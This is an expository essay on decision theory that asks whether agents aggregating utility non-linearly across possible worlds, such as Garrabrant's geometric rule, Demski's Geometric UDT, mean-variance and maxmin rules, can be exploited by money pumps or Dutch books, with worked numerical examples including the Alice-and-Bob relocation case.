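# Can agents that aggregate non-linearly across possible worlds be exploited by trades or bets?

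## The question and the concepts it needs

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a utility, which is a number, to each possible outcome of an option. It multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the products and takes the option with the highest total. Some proposed agents instead combine the utilities with a formula that is not a simple sum, such as a geometric mean. Such an agent's choice in one possible world can depend on what would have happened in another, and critics object that a trader who knows this can take its money.

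The mathematician Scott Garrabrant illustrates the dispute with a married couple, Alice and Bob, who act as a single agent in choosing where to live. Bob may get a job in California. They put the chance at 80 percent and will go if he gets the offer. Otherwise they will move to Atlanta, which Alice prefers, or Boston, which Bob prefers. They would pick Boston if those were the only options, because Bob's preference is stronger. But Bob gains so much from California, and California is so likely, that they think it fair to choose Atlanta if the job falls through. Suppose it does, and a trader who knows they would otherwise have chosen Boston offers to move them there for a small fee. If they accept, they pay for a move they could have planned for free. If they refuse, the trader earns nothing, but Bob goes to Atlanta because he might have gone to California.

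### Lotteries and the independence axiom

A lottery is a list of final outcomes with a probability for each. A final outcome describes everything about the result that the agent cares about. If a lottery L gives outcomes o₁, …, oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and u is the agent's utility function, then the expected utility of L is

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some u, if its preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness means that it can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity means that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity excludes, among other things, an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth running for an ordinary gain. The fourth axiom, independence, is the one in dispute. Write A ≽ B for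 "the agent likes A at least as much as B". Then for all lotteries A, B and C, and every probability p above 0,

A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, never changes which one the agent prefers.

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a defence of expected utility theory, gives a simple example of preferences that violate the theory. Someone prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both options. No utility function fits both preferences. With u($0) set at 0, the first requires u($1M) > ½u($3M), and the second requires ⅓u($3M) > ⅔u($1M), which simplifies to ½u($3M) > u($1M) and contradicts the first.

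Whether a preference violates independence depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. The best-known example is the Allais paradox, in which most people prefer a certain €1 million to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of €1 million, a 10 percent chance of €5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. When the 89 percent chance of €1 million that both options share is replaced with an 89 percent chance of nothing, most people switch to the option that could win €5 million. Ihor Kendiukhov (2026), in *On The Independence Axiom*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, counts this as a reasonable breach of the axiom. The philosopher Elliott Thornley answered in the comments that it may not be a breach, because winning nothing after passing up a sure million brings extra disappointment, and nothing with disappointment is a different outcome from nothing. Kendiukhov replied that anyone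 allowed to redescribe outcomes so freely can reconcile the axiom with any behaviour. Gustafsson limits redescription by counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. People will disagree about what rationality requires here, but one clearly has to fix the outcomes before looking for violations.

### Worlds, policies and aggregation rules

A possible world is one complete way things might turn out, given what the agent does not know at the start. It fixes the outcome of every chance event but leaves the agent's own choices open. A policy specifies what the agent does at every point it might reach. For Alice and Bob, choosing Atlanta is only part of the policy "California if the offer comes, otherwise Atlanta".

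An aggregation rule is a formula that combines a policy's results in each possible world into one score. Suppose a fair coin decides between two worlds. One policy yields 9 in the first world and 1 in the second, and another yields 4 in both. A probability-weighted sum gives the uneven policy 5 and the even one 4, but a geometric mean reverses the ranking, because it gives the uneven policy √(9 × 1) = 3 and the even one 4. Some agents also combine several value functions (utility functions), such as Alice's and Bob's, so their rule has to aggregate over those as well.

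That flip is consistent with independence. A geometric mean over worlds ranks policies exactly as the expected logarithm does, so an agent that uses it maximises expected utility, with a logarithmic utility function. Independence can fail for the couple because their rule first averages each spouse's utility over the worlds and then combines the two averages non-linearly.

### What counts as exploitation

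"Money pump" has a strict sense in this literature. As Gustafsson and Thornley both define it, an agent falls to a money pump if it pays for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing the whole layout of the decision problem beforehand. The definition requires this knowledge because losing to somebody better informed need not be a sign of irrationality.

An exchange under Kendiukhov's post shows how easy this is to forget. A driver will rescue a traveller stranded in a desert only if she is going to pay him $100 in town, and she foresees that once there she would not pay. One reader proposed selling her, for $999,999, a promise of slightly more than $100 if she pays the driver. The promise gives her a reason to pay, and so saves her life. The seller then promises her two cents for not paying, which cancels that reason, sells her a new inducement, and repeats the process until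 she has nothing left. Another reader pointed out that the scheme works only because she keeps giving a tiny probability to an offer that keeps coming. An expected utility maximiser with the same beliefs would also lose money, by betting that the next offer would not arrive. The first reader conceded the point.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose in every possible world. For example, someone who will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not, spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. The agent loses because it prices each bet separately. The loss does not depend on the order of events or on what the agent owned at the start.

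Paying 60 cents for a chance to win a dollar on a single toss of a fair coin, by contrast, is merely a bad bet, because half the time the buyer comes out 40 cents ahead. And a loss in one world need not be a mistake. A householder who insures against fire loses the premium in every world without a fire. Bob's disappointment in Atlanta is a loss of this sort, so it doesn't show that the couple's policy is faulty. To show that, a critic can try to show that the policy is dominated, meaning that some other available policy does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one.

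Gustafsson also does not count every missed gain as exploitation. For example, a person might receive an endless series of offers, each adding to a sum of money, with a fine if she accepts them all. Wherever she stops, she would have been richer if she had accepted one more. The same would be true of anyone who likes money, so missing a gain does not by itself show that she has been exploited.

### Four ways of choosing

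Whether an agent loses anything through a series of offers depends on how the agent looks ahead. Gustafsson begins with a newly hired academic in 1955 who has three possible contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but C to A for the money. Circular preferences like these are a cruder fault than violating independence, and they make it easy to see the differences between agents who look ahead in different ways.

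Suppose he holds A, and the dean will offer to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A less $20. A *myopic chooser* judges each offer as if it were the only choice he would ever make, so he accepts all three and ends up with A again, $20 poorer. A *naive chooser* starts on the plan he now likes best without asking whether he will keep to it. He may set out to get B, make two swaps, and then find that he prefers A less $20 to B. A *sophisticated chooser* uses backward induction: he predicts his later choices, working back from the last offer to the first, and chooses now on that basis. He sees that he would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave him with A less $20. He prefers C to that, so he accepts only the first swap and pays nothing. A *resolute chooser* picks the best policy at the start and carries it out. He can resolve to refuse every offer, and he keeps A.

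But foresight can also make an agent exploitable. The dean could start by asking for $20 to go away. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer him B in exchange for A, and if he refuses that, C in exchange for A. A sophisticated chooser reasons that he would accept the last offer and end up with C. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A less $20, so he pays the $20 to keep a contract he already had.

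| Chooser | Three swaps, fee last | Fee first, then two swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | pays for A | ends with C, pays nothing |
| Naive | may pay for A | ends with B or C, pays nothing |
| Sophisticated | ends with C, pays nothing | pays for A |
| Resolute | keeps A | keeps A |

A trader therefore has to fit the offers to the chooser. Kendiukhov at first overlooked this, writing that sophisticated choosers are safe from money pumps because they never form a plan that they later abandon. Thornley objected that they are not safe on the strict definition, since they sometimes settle for a result worse than one they could have had for free. Kendiukhov then added a correction to his post. After the correction, his defence of agents that violate independence depends on resolute choice. Gustafsson thinks resolute choice is not an adequate defence, because it seems to require people to act against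 what they prefer at the moment of acting.

### Updating and being updateless

When an updating agent makes an observation, it drops the possible worlds that the observation rules out and scores its options by the worlds that are left. An updateless agent chooses by the score of the whole policy, including worlds that observation has since ruled out. Alice and Bob know that the offer did not come, and they need that knowledge to tell which part of their policy applies, but they still count the California worlds when they judge whether Atlanta is fair.

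Being updateless is similar to being resolute, but a resolute chooser needs to have already made a plan. Suppose Alice and Bob had never considered Atlanta or Boston until the job vanished. If they are updateless, they can still work out which policy they would have chosen beforehand and follow it.

An updateless agent can use a non-linear rule, and so violate independence, but it does not have to. It can instead score whole policies by a weighted sum, which makes it an expected utility maximiser that chooses among policies rather than single acts.

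### Where the dispute came from

The formal case for independence that Kendiukhov thinks strongest goes back to Peter Hammond, who showed in 1988 that any agent with two properties must satisfy the axiom. The first is dynamic consistency, which means that the agent later does what it planned to do. The second, which decision theorists call consequentialism (unrelated to the ethical doctrine), is that the agent's choice at any point depends only on what is still possible from there. Edward McClennen's 1990 book on resolute choice developed a way to avoid this conclusion by keeping dynamic consistency and giving up consequentialism.

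The computer engineer Wei Dai reached the axiom through a different problem. He had suggested that AIs that want to cooperate may do better to merge than to trade, but then he noticed a difficulty. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another has the same goal for staples. At most one can succeed, and both would fail if they fought a ruinous war or split everything evenly. So they consider building a joint successor that maximises the sum of their utilities. Suppose the successor could achieve the paperclip goal with probability 0.90 or the staple goal with probability 0.88. It would then pursue only paperclips, and the staple AI, knowing this in advance, would refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that tossed a fair coin to choose between the goals, which gives them chances of 0.45 and 0.44. But no expected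 utility maximiser strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results, because an average cannot exceed the larger of the numbers averaged. So two agents that each satisfy the axiom may agree to merge only into one that violates it.

The pair could toss a trusted coin first and then build an ordinary maximiser for the winner, which would give both of them what they want. The violation would remain, because the pair, taken as one agent, would still prefer the toss to either result. The loser would also still have to honour the bargain after the toss.

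In 2009 Dai published a post arguing that preferences under indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of several observers one is, do not satisfy the independence axiom. In the 2026 discussion, he recalled that Vladimir Nesov had replied that the point extends to more general kinds of uncertainty, and that Dai wrote up updateless decision theory two months later, partly as a result. That write-up still used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, as a placeholder until somebody found something better.

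Garrabrant generalized the charge in December 2022, in an answer to the LessWrong question *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*. He wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumed or implied that an agent stops caring about possible worlds once an observation has ruled them out. He argued that agents whose way of choosing survives their own scrutiny keep caring about those worlds, so utility theory is a theoretical mistake as well as a poor description of people. He gave no proof there. Even if he is right about the arguments, it follows only that independence lacks a good argument, not that an agent does well to violate it.

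In a 2026 post, Kendiukhov brought these ideas together. He compared independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove and then found they could do without. Using Hammond's result, he argued that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. One commenter granted that this is logically possible but said Kendiukhov had given poor reasons for actually dropping consequentialism. Kendiukhov's main example was ergodicity economics, a programme that judges gambles by the long-run growth of wealth. Another commenter argued that an agent who judges gambles this way behaves like one that maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth, and so satisfies independence. Kendiukhov disagreed because the way the agent values gambles changes with the process that generates the wealth. The two did not resolve the disagreement.

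They were disagreeing about which rule the agent follows, and anyone who has to judge a given agent should start with that question. If the rule violates independence, the next step is to construct the trades and work out what the agent could lose by them. The third step is to check how the agent chooses, since the same offers can cost one agent money and another nothing. The last step is to check which offers the agent's policy covers, because keeping to a policy protects the agent only against those offers. Alice and Bob, for example, were not thinking about traders when they settled on Atlanta.

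## Writing down the aggregation rule and checking it

People have used the word "geometric" for at least three aggregation rules, one of which is ordinary expected utility theory with a particular utility function. To find out which rule an agent follows, one needs to write out the formula and see what the agent adds, what it multiplies, and in which order.

### Multiplying across possible worlds

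Take an agent with one utility function that scores a policy by the geometric mean of its utility across worlds. If the policy yields utilities u₁, …, uₙ in worlds with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its score is

G = u₁^p₁ × … × uₙ^pₙ = exp(p₁ log u₁ + … + pₙ log uₙ).

The exponential of a larger number is larger, so the policy with the highest G also has the highest expected log u. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?*, an essay on using this rule in ethics, gives an example often repeated by Ole Peters, the leading figure in ergodicity economics. A fair coin flip multiplies a person's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The arithmetic mean of the two factors is 1.05, so each flip raises expected wealth by 5%. But the geometric mean is √0.9, or about 0.95, so someone who took the gamble many times would almost certainly end up with less.

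This agent satisfies independence and never shows a *reversal on learning*. An agent shows one when it prefers X to Y now but knows that, whatever it learns, it will then find Y at least as good as X, and better in at least one case. This agent's expected log utility before an observation is the probability-weighted average of its values after each possible result. If Y is at least as good as X after every result and better after one of them, Y already has the higher average.

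Many other means work the same way. *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations* (StrivingForLegibility, 2024) shows that the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are all equivalent ways to describe an expected utility maximiser. Each mean applies an increasing function f to the utilities, takes the expectation, and then undoes f. Undoing f doesn't change the order of the policies, so the agent maximises the expectation of f(u). For the geometric mean, f is the logarithm, and for the harmonic mean, it is −1/u.

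*Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?* argues against the conclusion that the agent really has logarithmic utility. It treats the utility function and the averaging method as separate choices, because two people can agree on how good every outcome is and still average over uncertainty differently. A commenter replied that utility is by definition the function whose ordinary expectation a person's behaviour maximises. This disagreement doesn't affect whether a trader can exploit the agent, because both descriptions predict the same choices and a trader can only exploit choices.

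The equivalence fails at u = 0, where the logarithm is undefined. The geometric mean is still defined, but a single world with zero utility makes the whole score zero, however improbable that world is. The essay counts this as a failure of continuity, because no chance of a wonderful result can then make up for the slightest risk of a zero. Independence also fails, because the agent prefers a sure 4 to a sure 2 but is indifferent once a 1 percent chance of zero is mixed into both. An agent that gives every real option some chance of a zero would be indifferent among them all.

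One can repair this by replacing zero with a tiny positive number ε and comparing policies as ε shrinks. In the limit, the agent picks the policy with the lowest probability of a zero and breaks ties by the geometric mean of the other outcomes. This restores independence but not continuity. The agent would still turn down an enormous prize to avoid a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance of a zero, which would nearly always leave it worse off, but not with certainty. Gustafsson treats continuity separately for a related reason. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he claims compelling money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but claims less for continuity.

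The score also depends on where zero is set. In the earlier example, a policy yielding 9 or 1 on a coin toss scored 3, below a policy yielding 4 for sure. If one adds 10 to every utility, the uneven policy scores √(19 × 11), or about 14.5, and the even one 14, so the ranking reverses. An expected utility maximiser's choices would stay the same. In the essay's example, a geometric maximiser cares more about saving ten people if they are the last ten on Earth than if eight billion others are alive. So saying that an agent takes the geometric mean of its utility doesn't fully describe the agent unless one also says what has a utility of zero. Another commenter pointed out that this is awkward if utility measures welfare, since the rule needs every utility to be at least zero and there may be no limit to how bad an outcome can be.

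### Multiplying across value functions

Garrabrant's rule starts from several value functions, with a weight for each. The agent takes the ordinary expected utility of a lottery by each value function, and then the geometric mean of the results:

S = (E[u₁])^w₁ × … × (E[uₘ])^wₘ.

Alice and Bob follow a rule of this kind. The logarithm of the score is w₁ log E[u₁] + … + wₘ log E[uₘ]. Because the logarithm is now outside the expectation, we can no longer rewrite the score as a single weighted sum over worlds.

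Suppose there are two value functions with equal weight. Outcome X is worth 9 on the first and 1 on the second, and outcome Y is worth 1 on the first and 9 on the second. Each outcome scores √(9 × 1) = 3. A fair coin toss between them has an expected utility of 5 on both value functions, so it scores √(5 × 5) = 5. The agent strictly prefers the toss to either of its results, which no expected utility maximiser can do. It also violates independence, because it is indifferent between X and Y but not between their half-and-half mixtures with Y. Mixing X with Y gives the coin toss, which scores 5, while mixing Y with Y gives Y, which scores 3.

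Dai's merged AI fits the same pattern. The geometric mean of the two original AIs' chances of success is zero if the merged AI pursues only paperclips and about 0.445 if it tosses a coin to choose between their goals.

The order of the two steps is essential. If the agent first combined the two value functions within each outcome, it would get 3 for both X and Y, and any average of those over the coin toss would also be 3. Such an agent multiplies across value functions but still maximises expected utility.

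Under Garrabrant's order, an agent's preference can also reverse when it learns how the coin landed. Let Z be a sure outcome that both value functions rate at 4, so its score is 4. Before the toss, the agent prefers tossing to Z, by 5 to 4. After the toss, it has either X or Y. If it updates on the result, either one scores 3, so it prefers to swap for Z. An updateless agent still counts the side of the coin that did not come up, so it does not swap, because a policy of always swapping would lower its score from 5 to 4.

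Not every agent that Garrabrant calls geometrically rational behaves like this. His definition, which he calls provisional, allows any set of weights on value functions that take values in a fixed interval. One function can therefore have a weight of 1, which makes the agent an ordinary expected utility maximiser. His writing on the subject also covers rules that satisfy independence. *unpacking geometric rationality*, a December 2025 post that rebuilds his ideas from small pieces, uses them, as he does, to derive Kelly betting, which means choosing stakes to maximise the long-run growth of one's money. When a reader asked how Kelly betting fitted the definition, Garrabrant replied that the definition was more about bargaining, and that one can see a Kelly bettor as an expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility in wealth.

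### Multiplying gains over a fallback

In *Geometric UDT*, Demski (2025) proposed a rule for an AI that has to learn what people value. UDT stands for updateless decision theory. Learning seems to involve updating on evidence, which an updateless agent never does, so Demski asked whether such an agent could learn values at all.

In his example, people know that they value either puppies or rainbows, and think each equally likely. A superintelligent machine can find out which within three seconds of starting. If people value rainbows, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth nothing. If they value puppies, a universe of puppies is worth 90 and a universe of rainbows is worth nothing. Always making puppies has an expected value of 45, and always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. Finding out which one people value and then making it has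 an expected value of 95, so an updateless machine chooses this policy and responds to the evidence.

The difficulty comes with what Demski calls *nosy neighbours*. These are value functions that also count what happens in worlds where a different value function is the correct one. Someone who loves puppies might, for instance, care what would have happened to puppies in the world where people love rainbows. Suppose both hypotheses count both worlds equally. Each policy then has these values:

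| Policy | Value if people love rainbows | Value if people love puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Always rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Swap: puppies in rainbow-world, rainbows in puppy-world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Match: rainbows in rainbow-world, puppies in puppy-world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

An updateless machine that maximises expected value now makes rainbows in both worlds, even when it has overwhelming evidence that people want puppies.

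Demski's remedy is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a bargain. If they reach no agreement, the machine falls back on what an updating agent would do, which here means matching. Write Vᵢ(π) for the expected utility of policy π if hypothesis i is true, and b for the fallback. The machine chooses the policy that maximises

(V₁(π) − V₁(b)) × … × (Vₘ(π) − Vₘ(b)).

This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing the gains from an agreement. Always making rainbows is 100 better than the fallback if people love rainbows but 90 worse if they love puppies, so its product is −9,000. Always making puppies also gets −9,000. Matching and swapping bring no gain or loss on either hypothesis, so both get zero and tie for first. The formula excludes the all-rainbow policy but doesn't select anything better than the fallback, because on these numbers no policy is better on both hypotheses.

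With different numbers, the bargain can lead to a gain. Suppose a universe of rainbows is worth 120 in rainbow-world and 140 in puppy-world, and a universe of puppies is worth 90 in puppy-world and 100 in rainbow-world. Matching yields 120 if people love rainbows and 90 if they love puppies, while swapping yields 140 and 100. Swapping therefore gains 20 and 10, and the product of the gains is 200. Always making rainbows still has the highest expected value, 130 against 120 for swapping, but its product is 140 × (−90) = −12,600, so a machine that follows Demski's rule swaps.

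One reader thought the right answer to the original problem was always to make rainbows. The reader argued that if both hypotheses care about both worlds equally, there is no point in finding out which world we are in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski answered that this would be a catastrophe for people who turned out to love puppies, and that we know his rule is better by our true values, whichever they are. The table supports only part of his answer. The rule guarantees that nobody does worse than under the fallback, but if people love rainbows, always making rainbows is worth twice as much as matching.

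Demski describes his proposal as compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and Garrabrant's as incompatible with them. His reason is that no available policy is better than the chosen one on some hypothesis and at least as good on the rest, so by a theorem the chosen policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the hypotheses. He calls these probabilities a "fair prior", as opposed to the agent's honest one. His claim covers only the policy the agent chooses. The product still violates independence as a way of ranking lotteries, just as Garrabrant's rule does. With two hypotheses and a fallback worth zero on both, the product is the square of Garrabrant's score with equal weights, so the coin toss between X and Y gets 25, while X and Y get 9 each.

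### Does every improvement raise the score?

A rule is *monotone* if a policy's score goes up whenever the policy does better in some world and no worse in any other. If there are several value functions, the score should also go up when the policy does better by one of them and no worse by the rest. An agent that maximises a monotone score over whole policies never chooses a dominated policy, because the policy that dominates it would have scored higher. Without monotonicity, the agent can choose a dominated policy in a single step, even if no trader arranges a sequence of offers.

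Suppose a cautious agent scores a lottery by its mean minus 0.2 times its variance. Someone offers it a free ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning 10. The mean is 1 and the variance is 0.1 × 10² − 1² = 9, so the ticket scores 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Refusing the ticket scores 0, so the agent refuses, even though accepting could not leave it worse off. Committing to a policy in advance would not help, because the agent's highest-scoring policy is to refuse the ticket.

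More generally, a free 10 percent chance of a prize x scores 0.1x − 0.018x². The score rises until the prize reaches about 2.8, after which a bigger prize makes the ticket less attractive. It is negative for any prize above about 5.6. The agent also violates independence, because it prefers a sure 10 to a sure 0 but reverses that preference when each is mixed with a 90 percent chance of 0.

People do use rules of this type. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, write that investment decisions in financial economics commonly rely on the mean and variance of returns, a method Harry Markowitz introduced in the 1950s. *Modifying the mean-variance approach to avoid violations of stochastic dominance* (2010) proposes repairing this method by replacing the variance with the mean absolute semideviation, the average amount by which the result falls short of the mean,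 counting results above the mean as no shortfall. The agent multiplies this by a constant between −1 and 1 and subtracts the product from the expected utility. The free ticket has a semideviation of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so even the most cautious agent the formula allows gives it a score of 0.1 and accepts it.

The repaired rule is monotone but still violates independence. With the constant at 0.5, a sure 4 scores 4 and a one-in-two chance of 10 scores 5 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.75, so the agent takes the sure 4. Mixing a 90 percent chance of nothing into both options turns them into a one-in-ten chance of 4, which scores 0.22, and a one-in-twenty chance of 10, which scores about 0.26, so the agent's preference reverses. A rule can therefore violate independence without ever favouring a dominated policy, so one has to check the two properties separately.

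Rank-dependent rules have the same combination of properties. The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each increase in utility from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the weight is the square of the probability, and the utilities of nothing, €1 million and €5 million are 0, 1 and 1.5. In the Allais paradox, the sure million scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5, or about 0.985, so the agent takes the sure million. If the 89 percent chance of €1 million that both options share is replaced with an 89 percent chance of nothing, the choice is between an 11 percent chance of €1 million, which scores 0.0121, and a 10 percent chance of €5 million, which scores 0.015. The agent now switches to the chance of €5 million, as most people do. The rule is monotone as long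 as a higher probability always gets a higher weight.

Kendiukhov notes in *On The Independence Axiom* that John Quiggin's 1982 rank-dependent theory keeps independence only among gambles that rank the outcomes in the same order. Kendiukhov takes the popularity of this and other theories that relax the axiom as a sign that the axiom is too strong. Thornley objects that Quiggin meant to describe how people choose, not how they should choose. However, the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory of this kind as an account of rational choice.

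A worst-case rule, also known as maxmin, scores a policy by its worst result across worlds. Improving a result never lowers the score, but it doesn't raise the score if the improvement is outside the worst world. With two worlds, a policy that yields 4 in both ties with one that yields 4 in one and 9 in the other, so an agent that breaks ties carelessly may choose the first, which is dominated. The rule also violates independence, because a sure 5 beats a sure 4, but the two tie once each is combined with the same small chance of 0.

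Products can hide improvements in a similar way. Under Garrabrant's rule, one value function with an expected utility of zero makes the score zero. Suppose Alice and Bob had a child whose value function assigned zero to every available city. If they included the child in the product, all their policies would tie, including good and terrible ones. If every expected utility is above zero, the rule is monotone.

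Zeros are much harder to avoid in *Geometric UDT*, because each factor measures a gain over the fallback and many policies bring no gain on some hypothesis. Demski pointed out the worst case, in which one hypothesis is the negative of another. Anything better on one is then worse on the other, so every policy that harms neither has two factors of zero. Suppose we add such a pair to the example in which swapping brought gains of 20 and 10, and swapping makes no difference to the pair. The product is then 20 × 10 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the fallback, so the agent is indifferent to swapping even though it improves two hypotheses and makes none worse off. Demski confirmed to a reader that a single conflicting pair is enough to cause this.

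He added that even roughly opposite hypotheses cause trouble. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which he expects to happen often with machine learning, no policy can improve on the fallback without making things worse under some hypothesis. He suggested that it might be enough to satisfy a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, large enough that it very probably includes the correct one. Replacing zeros with a tiny ε would also deal with exact opposites, because swapping would score 200ε² and the fallback ε⁴. But the agent would then always favour the policy with the fewest zeros, even if its gains were minute.

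Another reader found that the product can reward losses. If a policy does worse than the fallback on both of two hypotheses, both factors are negative and their product is positive. In the original puppies-and-rainbows problem, a machine that made nothing would be 100 worse off on one hypothesis and 90 worse off on the other, so its product would be 9,000, higher than that of any policy in the table. As the reader expected, this is easy to rule out by excluding any policy that does worse than the fallback on at least one hypothesis. But the restriction doesn't address zeros, so Demski's own objection still stands.

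| Rule | Independence | Monotone? |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of one utility, always above zero | Kept | Yes |
| Geometric mean of one utility, zeros allowed | Violated | No, it ignores gains when another world has a zero |
| Garrabrant's rule, expected utilities above zero | Violated | Yes |
| Geometric UDT without restrictions | Violated as a ranking of lotteries | No, it ignores some gains and rewards some losses |
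| Rank-dependent | Kept only among lotteries that rank outcomes alike | Yes, if weights rise with probability |
| Worst-case | Violated | No, it ignores gains outside the worst world |
| Mean minus 0.2 × variance | Violated | No, it penalises some gains |
| Mean minus 0.5 × semideviation | Violated | Yes |

### Writing the difference into the outcomes

One critic of Garrabrant's example thinks that Alice and Bob never violated independence, and suggests writing the job offer into the outcomes. "Atlanta, after the offer failed to come" is then a different outcome from "Atlanta, when nobody ever mentioned California". A single utility function can rank Atlanta above Boston after a failed offer and below it otherwise. The couple maximise its expectation, so if the job offer fails to come, they refuse to pay the trader to move them to Boston. The critic prefers this account because the couple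 then care only about events in the world, whereas under Garrabrant's rule their preferences also depend on their own probabilities.

But the missing offer does not by itself explain the couple's choice. If the chance of an offer had been very small instead of 80 percent, Bob would have expected little from California, and they would have planned on Boston. The offer fails to come in both versions of the story, so a utility function that depends only on whether it came cannot fit both choices. The critic would also have to write the earlier probability into the outcome, as in "Atlanta, after an 80 percent chance of California". The outcome would then include a description of the lottery that produced it, so one could no longer mix it freely into other lotteries, which is the operation the independence axiom is about.

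Kendiukhov's complaint about free redescription applies to an outcome like that. In a note added to *On The Independence Axiom*, he says he is arguing only against an applied version of the axiom, in which outcomes are tangible things like money or lives saved. If outcomes can also include the history of the decision and the randomising mechanism, he thinks the axiom gives no guidance on what to do.

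Thornley's answer to the Allais paradox avoids this trap because it relies only on disappointment, and we can test whether disappointment explains people's choices. A commenter on Kendiukhov's post proposed replacing the prizes with donations to a charity the chooser values and never telling the chooser what the charity received, so that the result cannot disappoint them. One reader answered that they would still choose the sure million in one pair and the chance of five million in the other. Disappointment cannot explain this reader's choices, though this is one person's report about an imaginary choice, and others might answer differently.

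The same test counts against the critic's account of Alice and Bob. Under Garrabrant's rule, they choose Atlanta even if each spouse's utility depends only on the city and not on how they came to live there. If either spouse did care how they came to live there, that preference would belong in that spouse's own utility function, and the couple could apply the rule to the corrected numbers.

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with redescribing outcomes without limit. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Schwarz discusses alleged counterexamples to expected utility theory, such as a mother who would rather be fair when she gives a treat to one of her children. He thinks the disagreement over such cases is largely verbal. Economists want to predict what people buy, so they define utility over material goods, and a taste for fairness then looks like a violation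 of the theory. Philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's goals, so their outcomes have to include everything the agent cares about. Buchak, Jean Baccelli and Philippe Mongin object that including everything makes the theory trivial. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can fit the theory, and thinks this is how it should be.

Schwarz also rejects the limits that others have proposed. Gustafsson's limit treats two outcomes as the same when rationality requires indifference between them, and John Broome proposed a similar one. Schwarz imagines someone who irrationally prefers one such outcome to another and would pay to get it. Under either limit, her utility function assigns both outcomes the same utility, so her choice counts as a violation of expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that she acts as her desires recommend, but that her desire for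 one outcome over the other is irrational.

If Schwarz is right, conforming to expected utility theory is no evidence that an agent is safe from traders. His argument allows for an agent whose only goal is to behave in a certain way, and that behaviour might be swapping contracts in a circle and paying $20 each time round. Redescribing the outcomes doesn't change the agent's choices or how much money it has left. It can only change whether we say the agent got something for its money. If the academic with three contracts enjoys going round in a circle, he has bought some enjoyment for $20. To support that defence, we would want evidence that he would pay for the enjoyment even if no dean were offering him contracts.

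## Building a sequence of trades that makes the agent pay

To exploit an agent, a trader looks for two options whose ranking the agent will reverse after some piece of news. The trader can then charge the agent to switch options after the news or, if the agent foresees the switch, charge it beforehand to rule the switch out. Both schemes work on Alice and Bob as long as they update on what they learn.

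### Finding the reversal

Garrabrant describes the couple's preferences without numbers. These made-up utilities fit his story:

| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| California | 0.3 | 1 |

The chance of California is still 80 percent. The couple follows Garrabrant's rule with equal weights. The scores below are the products of the two expected utilities, because taking the square root would not change the ranking. As in Garrabrant's story, the partners cannot compensate each other, so Bob cannot, for instance, pay Alice to put up with Boston.

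If Atlanta and Boston are the only options, Atlanta scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and Boston scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the couple prefers Boston. Before they hear about the job, they are choosing between the Atlanta plan (California if the offer comes, otherwise Atlanta) and the Boston plan (California if the offer comes, otherwise Boston).

| Policy | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Score |
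|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta plan | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84 | 0.3024 |
| Boston plan | 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.30 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90 | 0.27 |

Now the couple prefers the Atlanta plan. The ranking changes because the product depends on proportional gains and losses. When California is ruled out, choosing Atlanta over Boston doubles Alice's utility but cuts Bob's by 60 percent, so the product falls. When California is likely, Bob's expected utility is already so high that planning on Atlanta lowers it by only about 7 percent, while Alice's rises by 20 percent, so the product rises.

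A weighted sum could not produce this change. Moving from Boston to Atlanta takes 0.3 from Bob and gives 0.3 to Alice, so whichever partner has more weight would get their preferred city in both comparisons.

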